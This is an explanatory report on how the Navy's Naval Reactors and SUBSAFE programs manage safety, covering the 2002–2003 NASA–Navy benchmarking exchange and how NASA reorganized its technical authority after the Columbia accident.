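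NR sorts causes into four categories: procedures, material, personnel and design. Most events have several causes, because NR's plants have several layers of protection. For example, a valve might leak because a part wore out, the inspection schedule was too slow to catch it, and an operator ignored an early sign. Corrective actions must address contributing factors as well as root causes. NR tracks each action and later checks whether it worked.

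This system is good for finding problems, but Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that incident counts alone can't show how NR's performance has changed over time. As its work with radiation improved, NR lowered the threshold for an incident so that people would keep reporting smaller problems. If the count rises, the work may have become worse, or NR may have started counting smaller problems.

To make comparisons over time, NR uses a Department of Energy rule that has hardly changed. The rule requires the department to appoint an investigation board if someone receives an external radiation dose of 10 rem or more, twice the federal annual limit for workers. Mueller and colleagues report that no event at NR's Energy Department facilities has ever met this criterion.

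However, the criterion can miss serious injuries. In 1955 a worker lost 65 percent of the hearing in one ear after a radioactive particle lodged there for about nine days. Dose records are more informative. Nobody in the program has received more than 2 rem in a year since 1979, which shows that NR protects its workers from radiation in routine work, but not how likely a reactor accident is.

### How lessons become requirements

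NR writes its lessons into the technical requirements that the next plant has to meet. This makes them harder to ignore than lessons in a database, which an engineer can easily forget to search. NASA had such a database in 2003. Managers had to consult it at certain points in a project, and NASA acknowledged that the system needed work.

If a valve keeps wearing out, for example, the ships' reports reach the headquarters engineers responsible for valves. These engineers can change the specification, which the laboratories must then follow in new designs. The requirements now draw on more than 7,600 reactor-years of operation, a total that grows by roughly 100 each year.

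NR also tries to preserve knowledge that is hard to write into a specification. It appoints experts in processes such as welding, brazing and heat treatment to advise all its facilities and contractors. In 2003, one laboratory was planning to videotape lectures by experts close to retirement.

NR's design rules for control panels can help an operator in an emergency. At Three Mile Island, more than 50 of roughly 800 alarms were already on before the accident, and about 100 more came on as it began, so the operators had to work out which ones mattered. NR allows only alarms that require an operator to respond, and its plants do not routinely run with uncorrected alarms. If an unexpected alarm comes on and the crew cannot clear it, they must tell the commanding officer. An alarm on a naval plant is therefore much more likely to mean that something new is wrong.

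### How the director finds out about problems

NR's director makes the final decision on many disputes, so he needs to know what is happening without relying on one chain of command. In 2003 about 40 people reported to him directly from headquarters, the field offices and the main contractors. The heads of the field offices and contractors spoke to him privately at least every two weeks and also sent him written reports. Commanding officers wrote to him every quarter, or every month while their ships were in maintenance.

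These channels overlap, which makes problems harder to hide. At a laboratory, for example, both the contractor and NR's field office would have to keep quiet. Rickover wanted these reports to explain in plain English what the problem was, what the person was doing about it and any help they needed. In the article that Yang reprints, he dismissed "management information systems" as gimmicks for managers who would not find things out for themselves.

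The director also helps choose the people who will run the plants. Rickover interviewed every officer who entered the program, and Houston told the Senate in 2026 that he still interviews hundreds of candidates. In 2003, engineers applying to headquarters interviewed with three senior staff and the director. Those he chose committed to five years and spent six months at a reactor engineering school at Bettis. All the managers, including the head of public communications, had technical training.

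Future plant operators spend 24 weeks at Nuclear Power School and another 24 weeks training on a working reactor, according to the Department of Energy. They must then qualify again on their own ship. When NASA visited, most operators had to requalify every two years, and a separate examining board tested each ship's engineering department every year.

Contracts can also affect what people report. NR paid the companies that ran its laboratories their costs plus a fixed fee, with no bonuses. A bonus for finishing early would have given a company a reason to play down a problem that might cause a delay. Even with a fixed fee, a company that wants to keep its contract still has a reason to please NR.

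NR has its own staff check its contractors' work. In 2003 it had about 70 people in the field office at each laboratory and between 6 and 20 at each shipyard. The shipyard staff could turn up unannounced on any shift and stop an unsafe operation. When field staff at a laboratory recorded a deficiency, the manager had a week to say how it would be corrected.

For larger audits, NR sends the people responsible for the requirements, typically a senior executive and the cognizant engineer. They know why a rule exists and can see whether it works in practice, whereas an auditor with a checklist might not. The shipyard or training site must first assess itself. NR then compares that assessment with the findings of the field office and the audit team, and criticizes the site if it missed a problem.

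This is a good way to find out whether people understand and follow a requirement, but it is probably less good for finding out whether the requirement is wrong, because its author may be the last to notice.

### The case for each kind of safety organization

The best argument for NR's approach is that the people who know the most about a system should be responsible for its safety. They can change a design early, when changes are still easy. A safety office that sees the design later may only be able to accept it or send it back. Having such an office may also lead engineers to think safety is someone else's job. The American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026) quotes what Rickover often said about responsibility: "You may share it with others, but your portion is not diminished."

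NASA's team found a related problem, which it called the "independence dilemma." People outside a program are freer to criticize it but often know less about it. The team also warned that each additional veto takes some authority, and with it some accountability, away from the project manager. If several people can block a decision, it may be hard to say who is responsible for a bad one.

The best argument for an independent office is that a whole program can come to accept the same risk. Asking every discipline to concur does not help much if they all share a mistaken assumption or are all under pressure to finish. SUBSAFE's complacency in the 1980s was this kind of problem.

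Rickover did not think it was enough to make people responsible for their own work. In a 1979 article, he wrote that even dedicated people make mistakes and that their work needs checking by "an independent source." NR has many such checks, but most of the people who do them answer to the director. On NASA's 0-to-5 scale of independence, the head of NR's safety section is at level 2 and SUBSAFE's safety office is at level 3. Outside review comes mainly from the NRC, which looks at new reactor designs, and from occasional congressional audits.

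The same person is responsible for making the reactor safe and for making it work, so the director also has to weigh safety against other goals. NR's first prototype reactor, S1W, had so many safety interlocks that it would not keep running, so Rickover had some of them disabled. He may well have been right, since a submarine that loses power at the wrong moment is also in danger.

NASA's comparison with the space shuttle is the strongest evidence that NR's structure is not enough by itself. The NASA team thought the shuttle program was organized more like NR than like SUBSAFE, because shuttle managers also settled most safety issues within the program. The shuttle Columbia was lost in February 2003, during NASA's exchange with the Navy.

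NR also set requirements that people could meet and kept exceptions to a minimum, while the shuttle program set some requirements that it knew it might not meet and then issued waivers. NASA did not require all its program and project managers to take regular training in system safety. If NR is safer, these differences may matter more than where its safety engineers work within the organization.

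The lessons of SUBSAFE and NR therefore partly conflict. Both programs insist on clear requirements, written evidence and frequent audits. But SUBSAFE gives a veto to people outside the project, while NR lets any affected engineer object and leaves the final decision to the director. An organization copying the Navy has to choose one approach or decide where to use each.

Whether a separate technical authority should have a veto probably depends on who is in charge. A SUBSAFE program manager may know less about a weld than the technical authority does, so it makes sense to give the authority a veto. NR's director has a technical background, controls the requirements and will usually be there for years, so a veto would add less there, though it would add more if NR ever had a poor director.

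### What the NR model depends on

NR has one mission, naval nuclear propulsion, and its two laboratories work on nothing else, so they do not have to balance NR's standards against those of another customer. NR also keeps each plant until disposal, so it will have to deal with the consequences if an engineer approves a weak component to save time.

The model also depends on people staying. Rickover's first rule in the 1979 article was that people should act as if they will keep their jobs indefinitely. NR asks its engineers to treat their decisions as responsibilities they will have for the rest of their careers. Engineers can believe this more easily when many people, including the director, do stay.

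Houston calls this a "career-for-life model" and gives an example of its value. NR recently refueled two Los Angeles-class submarines, its first refuelings of that class in nearly 15 years, using reactor cores that had been in storage for decades. Documents must have helped, but so would people who remembered the work. Houston also warned that it is becoming harder to attract and keep skilled staff, because employers across the economy want them.

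Stable suppliers help for similar reasons. In 2003 NR had only 30 to 35 critical suppliers, and many of its key contractors got a large part of their business from the Navy. The Department of Energy says many equipment manufacturers have worked with NR for several decades. They have had time to learn why its standards are so strict.

The companies that run the laboratories have changed, though. Seapower's *Naval Reactors Awards Naval Nuclear Laboratory Contracts to Fluor Marine Propulsion* reports that Fluor replaced Bechtel after winning an open competition. The contracts could be worth about $30 billion over ten years. The government owns the laboratories, so the sites and their records can stay in place when the contractor changes.

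A less obvious drawback of having one contractor is that the laboratories' checks on each other may be somewhat less independent. In 2003 Bechtel ran Bettis and a Lockheed Martin subsidiary ran Knolls, and NR used each laboratory to check the other's designs. Now the same company runs both. Their engineers can still disagree, but the managers above them no longer work for different companies.

Finally, NR changes its designs slowly. It had developed 27 plant designs by 2003, but after an early trial of liquid-metal cooling it based all its later warship designs on pressurized water. It avoids departing from an existing design unless there is a clear benefit. The reactor for the new Columbia-class submarine has taken more than two decades to develop. Changing designs slowly leaves time for laboratories to review each other's work and for engineers to argue over a letter. It also makes lessons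 from old plants likely to apply to new ones.

The reactors are also forgiving. NASA thought a reactor failure was less likely to turn into a catastrophe quickly than a failure on the shuttle or elsewhere on a submarine. If NR's engineers miss something, the crew has a better chance of correcting it before anyone gets hurt.

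## How the Navy explained itself to NASA without describing the reactor

Much of the public information about how SUBSAFE and Naval Reactors (NR) work exists because NASA asked for it. NASA and the Navy agreed to study each other's safety practices in a benchmarking exchange, and NASA published two reports on what it learned. The first, dated 20 December 2002, is mostly about SUBSAFE, and the second, dated 15 July 2003, is about NR. The Navy checked the facts in both, and neither explains how to build a submarine reactor.

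### A request made before the loss of Columbia

NASA went to the Navy before the space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003. NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, wrote to the Secretary of the Navy in July 2002, according to an announcement that SpaceNews carried, and a joint team formed in August.

O'Keefe had been Secretary of the Navy. According to the plan attached to his letter (reprinted in NASA, 2002), he had seen the Navy operate safely while money was tight and it was building few submarines. He thought NASA could learn from that. NASA was also considering nuclear power for spacecraft, so it had a particular reason to be interested in NR.

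In the plan's short section on security, NASA proposed a dedicated security liaison officer and asked what clearance its team would need. NASA did not publish the Navy's answer, but NR later held classified discussions with the team, so at least some members must have had clearances.

NASA's two reports and Sullivan's testimony give the main dates:

- **13–15 August 2002:** The joint team holds its first meeting at the Washington Navy Yard.
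- **17–19 September:** NASA sits in on a meeting of SUBSAFE directors from headquarters, the shipyards and the fleet.
- **23–27 September:** In Groton, Connecticut, NASA watches the Navy audit Electric Boat and the Navy office that supervises it.
- **1 October:** NR gives NASA an overview, and its director, Admiral Bowman, speaks to the team.
- **16–23 October:** NASA studies submarine construction at Electric Boat and repair work at Portsmouth Naval Shipyard.
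- **5–7 November:** The Navy team attends meetings of NASA's safety advisory panel in Houston.
- **13–17 January 2003:** Forty people from NAVSEA spend a week at Kennedy Space Center.
- **30 January:** NASA and NR plan more detailed meetings.
- **15 May:** NASA managers attend NR's seminar on the Challenger accident.
- **9 and 13 June:** NR holds classified discussions with the NASA team.

The team saw Columbia up close at Kennedy. The shuttle broke up two days after the planning meeting with Naval Reactors, and the exchange stopped until mid-April. NASA had planned to watch the Navy's certification audit of the submarine Asheville in February, but by July it had still not observed such an audit. The Navy's study of NASA did not resume until October.

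Most of NASA's close study of NR therefore came after the accident. NASA's list of its meetings with NR gives start and end times, which add up to about 25 hours over five days, including any breaks. Fifteen of those hours were in May and June. The accident must have made NASA's questions more urgent, but the two sides were already talking before it, and the team had chosen its topics the previous summer.

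### What NASA saw and what it was told

The Navy and NASA agreed on five topics: management and organization, safety requirements, how people implement them, how the Navy verifies compliance, and how it certifies a submarine. NASA could ask who writes a welding rule, how a shipyard follows it, who checks the work and who signs for it. The Navy could answer these questions without revealing how deep the submarine can dive or what its reactor core looks like. By agreeing on these topics, the two sides steered the exchange toward lessons about practice before anyone had to refuse an answer.

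NASA's team still received more than it could publish. The December report lists 75 documents that the team reviewed or exchanged. Fourteen are marked either "for official use only" or as closed to foreign nationals. They include the SUBSAFE manual and a maintenance standard for torpedo tube valves. NASA published only the titles of these documents.

Only four entries on the list came from NR: the program's handbook, a set of slides, and two statements Rickover made in 1979 after Three Mile Island. The list dates from before the classified discussions, so NR may have shown NASA more later. But while the SUBSAFE side was handing over restricted manuals, NR seems to have given NASA little that an interested citizen could not have found.

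NR could probably explain itself better in meetings than in documents. The official definitions of protected information are so broad that they cover much of what NR does for safety. In a meeting, an NR engineer could judge each question as it came up, and NASA could ask again if an answer was too vague.

NASA could check some of what it heard about SUBSAFE at Groton, where it watched Navy auditors examine a shipbuilder's procedures for five days. An audit like this suits visitors because they don't need to know how much pressure a weld must withstand to see whether the yard can produce the welder's qualification records. The people at the yard knew that NASA was there, and some may have behaved better than usual, but a week-long audit is harder to stage than a briefing.

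NASA had no comparable opportunity with NR. NASA's list of events hosted by NR contains four meetings and one training seminar, but no visit to a laboratory or training reactor and no NR audit. Its account of NR therefore rests almost entirely on what NR told it, whereas its account of SUBSAFE rests partly on what the team saw.

### Who approved the text

The Navy reviewed the December report for accuracy and, as NASA acknowledged, "in many cases offered clarifying text." In July, three people signed to confirm that they had helped develop and check the factual content: J. Steven Newman, who led NASA's team; Storm Kauffman, the head of NR's reactor safety section; and A. H. Ford, the deputy head of the SUBSAFE office. Their signatures covered the description of NR and the comparison with the space shuttle program, but not the recommendations, which were NASA's alone.

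This arrangement gave the Navy a good reason to cooperate, because it could correct mistakes and presumably catch anything secret before publication. NASA stayed free to decide what to do with the lessons. But all the recommendations were about NASA, and nobody had the job of recommending changes to NR, so the arrangement protected NASA's independence only in judging itself.

Walter Cantrell, a member of NASA's team, was a retired Navy rear admiral, and the head of NASA had once run the Navy Department. People with a Navy background can ask better questions, but they may also be quicker to believe the answers.

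The reports include some facts that do not flatter the Navy. The December report mentions shipyard incidents in the 1980s that showed "a loss of safety focus." The July report acknowledges that outside safety assessment of naval reactor plants is limited to reviews by the NRC and its advisory committee. However, NASA did not publish the changes the Navy requested, so readers cannot tell whether the Navy asked NASA to remove anything, or why.

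### Principles without numbers

The July report describes the reasoning behind NR's classified requirements but leaves out the numbers. NASA did not publish how many things must go wrong together before a plant becomes unsafe, or how many minutes operators would have in which to respond. It also did not publish the findings of the separate groups that analyze each plant.

An independent engineer would need the missing numbers to judge whether the plant is safe, but they could also help an adversary looking for a weakness. Without them, a reader of NASA's report can copy NR's principles but cannot check how well NR has applied them.

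NASA illustrated the principles with a diagram of barriers between a hazard and an accident. The barriers include large safety margins, spare equipment and operators who can back up the machinery. Each barrier has holes, and an accident happens only if the holes line up. The diagram could describe a chemical plant with small changes. NASA borrowed the idea from James Reason's book *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*.

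The report is similarly general about NR's analysis of possible accidents. NR takes its scenarios from its own operating experience and from the NRC's guidance for civilian power stations. The results go into classified reports, which the NRC reviews for new plant designs.

NASA also published a list of nine questions that NR might ask when it traces a critical component before certification. They include who installed the part, who inspected the work, who witnessed the test, and where the workers' training records are. The most technical is a request for data on fracture toughness, a metal's resistance to crack growth, and it does not specify the metal or the toughness required.

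The December report repeats the same nine questions, almost word for word, to describe a SUBSAFE audit. NASA called the list "notional" both times. NASA could use one list for a hull valve and a reactor part, which shows how easily the practice transfers. It also means that the list contains almost nothing specific to NR.

The report has much more detail on how NR tests a new reactor plant. The work has seven phases:

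1. Inspectors check that the equipment is installed as the plans require.
2. Engineers calibrate the instruments and run the fluid systems at low temperature and pressure.
3. They test each system separately, gradually raising the temperature and pressure.
4. They test how the systems work together.
5. The reactor starts up for the first time, meaning that it sustains a chain reaction.
6. Engineers make the final calibrations and run the plant at different power levels.
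7. The crew tests the plant at sea.

Before the first startup, a team from headquarters examines the crew, and the director must personally give permission. He also directly supervises the tests at sea. At every phase, engineers compare the results with limits they set beforehand, though NASA does not state what those limits are.

A Joint Test Group at the shipyard approves the test documents and results. Its members represent the shipyard, NR's local field office, the ship's crew and the laboratory that led the design. They must all agree, and any of them can stop an operation that looks unsafe. NR's safety section at headquarters has no such veto. NR seems to rely on the director's judgment when engineers disagree about a design, but to require unanimity when people are about to run a reactor.

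NASA's report does not cover how NR checks the software that helps run a reactor, or what mechanical backups exist. NASA and NR left both subjects for a later discussion. In October 2003, 18 NAVSEA software experts spent a week with their NASA counterparts, but Sullivan described that visit as part of the Navy's study of NASA.

### What the figures cover

The July report gives the number of people at NR headquarters and in each type of field office, the number of reactors (103 at the time), and the number of people working at the two laboratories (about 5,500). These figures show how much effort goes into supervision while revealing little about the reactors.

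The figures on problems are older and come from congressional auditors, who studied NR's laboratories and land-based reactors in the early 1990s. Over three years, NR's field offices carried out 919 formal audits at the laboratories, or about six a week, and headquarters carried out 28 more. One laboratory produced 199 reports of radiological deficiencies in a single month. The auditors concluded that nearly all the problems were minor and that the high numbers showed how thorough NR was.

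That is a reasonable interpretation, and the auditors had read many of the reports themselves. But the figures, which show how hard NR looks for problems at its laboratories, were about ten years old when NASA published them, and none covers ships at sea. For the fleet, NASA wrote only that there had been "very few" cases of radioactive skin contamination in the past five years, so a reader can't tell how often problems occur on NR's ships.

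### Twelve disclosures, sorted

The following table sorts twelve items from the July report by the kind of knowledge they contain.

| What NASA published | Kind of knowledge | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers in each affected discipline must agree in writing or record a dissent | Practice lesson | Any actual dissent |
| The person responsible for a requirement helps audit it | Practice lesson | The findings of particular audits |
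| Nine questions for tracing a component | Practice lesson | The component and the strength it needs |
| The Joint Test Group must be unanimous | Practice lesson | The limits that test results must meet |
| Headquarters examines the crew before the first startup | Practice lesson | How crews have performed |
| The commanding officer must write to the director about each incident | Practice lesson | The number of incidents in the fleet |
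| An O-ring failed on Challenger | Incident lesson from NASA | Little, because the investigation was public |
| Operators at Three Mile Island faced about 150 alarms | Incident lesson from a civilian plant | Little, for the same reason |
| Fuses blew and wires came loose at NR's land-based reactors | Incident lesson, in summary | The plant, the cause and the remedy |
| Naval reactors partly regulate themselves and can withstand battle shock | Design information, very general | How large the margins are |
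| The main accident types are too much power and too little cooling | Design information, very general | How likely each one is and what it would do |
| NR has experts in 27 manufacturing, inspection and control processes | Design information, indirect | Which parts need each process |

Another organization could adopt any of the six practice lessons without knowing the details in the last column, though an example of a real dissent might help.

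The design information is mostly what an engineer would expect. Too much power and too little cooling are also the main worries at a civilian power station. The list of 27 processes, which includes cladding, nickel plating and electrical discharge machining (cutting metal with sparks), probably comes closest to revealing something useful to someone trying to copy the plant. It shows which techniques NR cares about, but these are common in industry, and NASA does not say which parts they are used for.

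The incident lessons are the weakest group. The two detailed examples happened outside the Navy. For NR's own plants, NASA's report only summarizes minor mishaps and does not describe any one event from beginning to end. Choosing a different twelve items would therefore change the totals but could not add such an account.

The July report is therefore good evidence that a secret program can share lessons about its practices, but almost no evidence that one can publish lessons from its own incidents. NR may have gone further in private, since its reporting of incidents and corrective actions was one of the subjects for the June meetings. If NR described real events there, those lessons reached people with clearances at another government agency, and the public cannot tell what they were.

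The SUBSAFE side was more open about failure. The Navy told NASA and Congress a good deal about what probably sank Thresher. But by 2003 the sinking was forty years old, and Congress had held hearings on it in 1963 and 1964. Discussing it did not require the Navy to disclose a recent failure on a submarine still in service.

### The Challenger seminar

Naval Reactors taught NASA more about NASA's own Challenger accident than about any other incident. Its Knolls laboratory ran a three-hour seminar on the accident, which drew partly on *The Challenger Launch Decision* by the sociologist Diane Vaughan. Sessions averaged about 35 people.

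NASA's managers attended the 143rd session, at the Washington Navy Yard. Admiral Bowman opened it. Charlie Thompson, a materials expert at Knolls, gave the technical presentation, and Mike Quinn, the head of the laboratory, led the discussion.

The seminar took place three and a half months after the loss of Columbia. Bowman and Quinn both told the audience that they had not changed the standard seminar because of the accident or for NASA. NASA's managers were therefore watching ordinary NR training, which is better evidence about the program than a presentation prepared for visitors. This was the closest NASA came to observing NR at work.

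NASA reported that 15 senior managers accompanied its team at the event, but Sullivan told Congress that NR had hosted 45 senior NASA managers. He may have been counting everyone in the room.

NASA knew before the Columbia accident that the Navy was making better use of Challenger's lessons than it was. In the December report, NASA acknowledged that it had not yet made Challenger part of a formal training program, and it suggested that its managers consider offering NR's seminar. NASA had all the technical details and many employees who remembered the accident, but the Navy had turned the same material into a class and kept teaching it. Publishing what went wrong makes the lesson available, but somebody still has to teach it, and the Navy did that more consistently than NASA.

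Information flowed both ways, but by late October 2003, according to Sullivan, nearly all of the exchange had consisted of the Navy describing itself to NASA.

### Three agreements and a promised final report

NASA and NAVSEA signed three agreements to keep learning from each other. The earliest, signed on 15 August 2003, let them share information about suppliers. According to Aviation Week's *Navy, NASA sign agreement to share contractor information*, NASA gained access to the Navy's database on the quality of suppliers' products.

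This was a practical way to share lessons from incidents without revealing a design. If a company had sent the Navy defective valves, NASA could find out before ordering from the same company, without learning what the valves did on a submarine. It is unclear whether the database covered reactor parts, because NR had a separate supply system.

In early December 2003, NASA announced an agreement for NASA and the Navy to take part in each other's engineering investigations and technical analyses (NASA, 2003). This agreement could pass on more lessons from incidents than the other two, because people from both sides could examine the evidence together. It is unclear whether NASA's engineers ever joined a Navy investigation.

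The agreement on audits took longer. In October 2003 Sullivan described it as nearly ready, but *NASA, NAVSEA to collaborate on safety audits*, in Aviation Week, puts the announcement on a 16 February, probably in 2005. NASA's announcement, which SpaceNews carried, gives some evidence that the cooperation was real. NASA staff had observed a SUBSAFE audit at a Navy shipyard, and NAVSEA staff had taken part in a safety audit as NASA prepared to fly the shuttle again. The two sides planned more exchanges for that year. It is unclear how many took place or how long the agreements lasted.

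NR appears to have had little role in these arrangements. The Navy officials who signed the agreements on investigations and audits came from ship design and undersea warfare. When NASA described its plans for joint audits in July 2003, the only Navy audits it mentioned were SUBSAFE's. The lasting part of the exchange seems to have been mainly with the side of the Navy that had shared its documents more freely from the start.

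The December 2002 report had also promised a joint NASA-Navy final report for August or September 2003. NASA instead issued the July report, which it called a progress report and which lists unfinished work. Sullivan told Congress on 29 October that the exchange was continuing but did not mention a final report. It is unclear whether the two sides ever finished one.

A joint report could have included what the Navy thought of NASA. Less than three weeks before Columbia broke up, forty people from NAVSEA had spent a week at Kennedy learning how NASA certified the shuttle as safe to fly. Neither of NASA's reports includes the NAVSEA group's findings.

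## What NASA did with the lessons

When the space shuttle Columbia took off in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off its external fuel tank and hit the front edge of a wing. As the shuttle reentered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas entered the wing through the damage. Columbia broke apart, and all seven astronauts died.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA's organization had as much to do with the accident as the foam did. Foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. Engineers assessing the damage asked for pictures of Columbia in orbit. Managers refused, so the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that might have shown it. They estimated the damage with a model meant for debris 400 times smaller. The team managing the mission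 discussed their 40-minute briefing for three minutes.

The safety staff in these meetings said very little. They depended on the shuttle program for money, and the program controlled schedule, cost, safety, technical requirements and any waivers of them.

NASA initially told the Board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of trouble. The Board learned from its seven-month investigation that NASA did not work this way. It did not investigate the Navy in the same way, and much of what it wrote about the Navy repeats what the Navy had already told NASA.

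NASA had received similar advice before. After the Challenger accident in 1986, a presidential commission recommended a safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority. In 1990 congressional auditors found that safety staff at NASA's field centers still got most of their funding from the projects they were supposed to check. Another team warned in 1999 that the safety organization was not independent enough, and in 2002 a task force suggested giving an independent safety office one of three "keys" needed for a launch.

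### How the Board compared NASA with the Navy

The Board chose three programs as models for NASA: Naval Reactors (NR), SUBSAFE and the launch verification work of the Aerospace Corporation, which advises the Air Force on rockets. Its main contrasts with the Navy were these:

| Subject | Navy programs | NASA in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Waivers | SUBSAFE grants very few | NASA waived requirements more easily |
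| Checking compliance | A separate SUBSAFE office does it | The shuttle program controlled both engineering and safety |
| Past accidents | Both programs train people on them | NASA did not use its own accidents to train new engineers or managers |
| Disagreement | NR's managers look for minority opinions | Dissent had trouble getting past middle managers |
| Technical advice | NR requires formal written reports | Officials often used presentation slides |
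| Old lessons | NR records the reason for every requirement | Managers could choose whether to use a database |

One slide about Columbia shows why it matters whether engineers write reports or slides. Its title suggested that the damage estimates were cautious. The foam was hundreds of times larger than anything in the test data, but this appeared only in the last line. A senior manager could easily have read the slide without realizing that the crew might die. NR's rule that engineers write out their reasoning would not have guaranteed a better decision, but it would have made the size difference harder to miss.

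The Aerospace Corporation had about 2,200 technical staff in 2003. They follow a rocket from its design requirements to its launch, then send the Air Force a letter stating whether they have verified that it is ready. The Board credited this process with a failure rate of 2.9 percent, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial launches. The process probably does not explain the whole difference, because the two groups may have been flying different rockets, some newer than others.

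The Board concluded that all three programs kept technical authority separate from the managers responsible for cost and schedule. This describes SUBSAFE and the Aerospace Corporation well but NR less well, because NR's director is responsible for technical decisions as well as cost and schedule. Copying NR faithfully might have left the shuttle program's structure much as it was, with a stronger technical leader in charge.

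What the Board recommended was closer to SUBSAFE. It wanted an independent technical authority that would:

- set the technical standards for the shuttle and be the only body that could waive them;
- decide what counts as an anomaly;
- run the systems for analyzing failures and reporting hazards;
- verify independently that each shuttle was ready to launch.

The Board wanted NASA headquarters to fund the authority directly and the authority to have no responsibility for schedule or cost. It also wanted the headquarters safety office to directly control the shuttle's safety staff. The Board warned that people inside NASA would resist these changes.

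### Congress and the choice of a model

NASA accepted the whole report, but its first plan included little about the technical authority. According to a briefing paper in the House Committee on Science's *NASA's Response to the Columbia Report* (2004), the record of a hearing on 10 September 2003, NASA was still working out what to do. It planned to fly again as early as March 2004. The Board required only a detailed plan for the reorganization before that flight, and NASA could reorganize later.

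The shuttle program had more than 3,000 waivers, and over a third of them had not been reviewed in more than ten years. Among other things, the waivers let the shuttle keep flying with the foam problem unsolved, although its design requirements did not allow any debris to hit the heat shield. NASA promised to review every waiver by January. The Board doubted that the shuttle program could critically review waivers it had written itself.

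NASA also had to decide who would judge whether it was ready to fly. After Challenger, a National Academy of Sciences panel could reject NASA's technical changes, and it rejected the first two designs for a new booster joint. The Academy offered to help again in 2003, but NASA apparently turned it down. Instead, it appointed a task group, led by the former astronauts Thomas Stafford and Richard Covey, that could only advise. Sean O'Keefe, NASA's administrator, did not want outsiders to sign off on the flight because he thought this would confuse the message that NASA's managers were accountable for safety. Rickover had made a similar argument about responsibility, but he also wanted independent checks.

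The House committee heard from the model organizations on 29 October. Its chairman, Boehlert, said in *Rep. Boehert Opening Statement at Hearing on NASA's Organizational and Management Challenges* that earlier reviews had made similar recommendations and that NASA had apparently ignored them. He accepted that NASA would have to adapt any of the models, but he thought the ideas it was circulating fell "significantly short of the mark."

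According to SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization*, the witnesses gave NASA different advice:

- Admiral Bowman, the director of NR, described a very flat organization in which he was also the chief safety officer and heard about problems as they happened.
- Ray Johnson of the Aerospace Corporation emphasized that his organization was completely separate from the Air Force programs it checked, though it worked closely with them.
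- Rear Admiral Sullivan talked about fighting complacency in SUBSAFE.
- Deborah Grubbe, the head of safety at the chemical company DuPont, described rewarding people who brought problems to light.

Bowman's and Johnson's advice is hard to combine. NASA could make the person running the program responsible for safety, or it could give that responsibility to people outside the program. Bowman's approach depends on having a director like NR's.

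Admiral Harold Gehman, who had led the Columbia investigation, argued for changing NASA's structure. Senior managers had just had to step in to a dispute over whether to send a new crew to the International Space Station, and Gehman complained that "the system did not take care of this problem itself." He did not want to rely on them to step in a year later, when the pressure to launch would be back.

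### The technical authority NASA built

In July 2003, NASA created the first new body, the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, at its Langley center in Virginia. It gives programs a second opinion by running its own tests and analyses. NASA first presented it as a step toward what the Board wanted, then withdrew that description when the Board publicly disagreed. The center could tell a program that it was wrong, but it did not control the requirements or the waivers.

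By early 2005 NASA had also set up an independent technical authority. The chief engineer held it and delegated it by written warrant to experts in particular systems and disciplines. These experts could refuse to allow a departure from a requirement without answering to the shuttle's managers. NAVSEA also delegates technical authority by warrant, so this was probably the closest NASA came to copying the Navy.

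That arrangement lasted about a year. In 2006, under a new administrator, Michael Griffin, NASA began to run technical authority through its field centers. An engineer can work on a program every day but answer to the center's engineering managers on technical matters. Safety and medical staff have similar lines of authority. If a program manager and a technical authority disagree, they can take the dispute as high as the administrator.

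The new version was easier to staff and kept experts close to the work. It also kept technical authorities separate from program managers, but it dropped the Board's idea of a single body responsible for every standard and waiver and nothing else. Center directors want major programs to stay at their centers, so they may find it harder to back an engineer who is delaying one.

NASA still uses this arrangement, but changed its leadership in May 2026. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Announces Major Reorganization* reports that Amit Kshatriya, the associate administrator and NASA's most senior civil servant, is now also chief engineer. The center directors report to him, while the directorates that run the missions report to the administrator. NASA presented the change as a way to protect "autonomy in critical engineering decisions."

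Having the chief engineer also oversee the centers could work, because he no longer supervises the mission directorates and has enough rank to win an argument with them. But he now has to deal with the centers' concerns about staff and money, and the Board had wanted the technical authority to have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Combining the jobs makes NASA a little more like NR, though the chief engineer doesn't have the fixed eight-year term that NR's director has.

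### Which naval practices NASA kept

NASA partly copied SUBSAFE's separation of powers. Its engineers can object without the program manager's permission, as they can in SUBSAFE. However, NASA has never given its safety office a veto as clear as the one SUBSAFE's has.

NASA's rules now give people who disagree with a decision the right to put their reasons in writing and appeal to higher managers. This is similar to NR's concurrence rule, but NR requires the author of a letter to ask for objections. The person who disagrees at NASA usually has to start the process, which takes more courage.

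NASA took up training on past accidents more slowly than the Navy did. It holds a day of remembrance each year and has built a program at Kennedy Space Center around the losses of Apollo 1, Challenger and Columbia. But NASA seems to rely more on ceremonies and optional courses, while SUBSAFE's yearly session on Thresher is mandatory.

NASA adopted strictness about requirements less than any other practice. Reviewing 3,000 waivers was a good start, but an organization can review waivers thoroughly and still keep granting them. The shuttle could not meet the rule against debris without a redesign that NASA had not managed. Applying that rule as strictly as SUBSAFE applies its own would have forced NASA to ground the shuttle or change the rule.

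### The return to flight

The Stafford-Covey task group judged in 2005 that NASA had met 12 of the Board's 15 conditions for flying again. The three it had not fully met were about the shuttle itself: stopping debris, strengthening the heat shield, and being able to inspect and repair it in orbit. The group accepted NASA's work on the technical authority, but the Board had asked only for a plan at that stage, so the group did not judge whether the authority worked.

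Seven members of the group added much harsher observations of their own. They thought that NASA had continued to let launch dates drive its work, that its engineering had often lacked rigor, and that its leaders had not learned some of the lessons of Columbia. One of the seven, William Wegner, had been Rickover's deputy at NR. His view deserves extra weight here because he knew the naval model from the inside, though he may have held NASA to a standard that few organizations could meet.

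Discovery flew in July 2005 and lost a large piece of foam. The foam missed the shuttle, but NASA stopped flying for another year, which was a better response than it had usually given to foam loss before the Columbia accident.

The shuttle flew 22 times after the Columbia accident, until it retired in 2011, without losing a crew. This is very weak evidence that the reforms worked, because NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of completing another 22 flights without a loss was about two in three.

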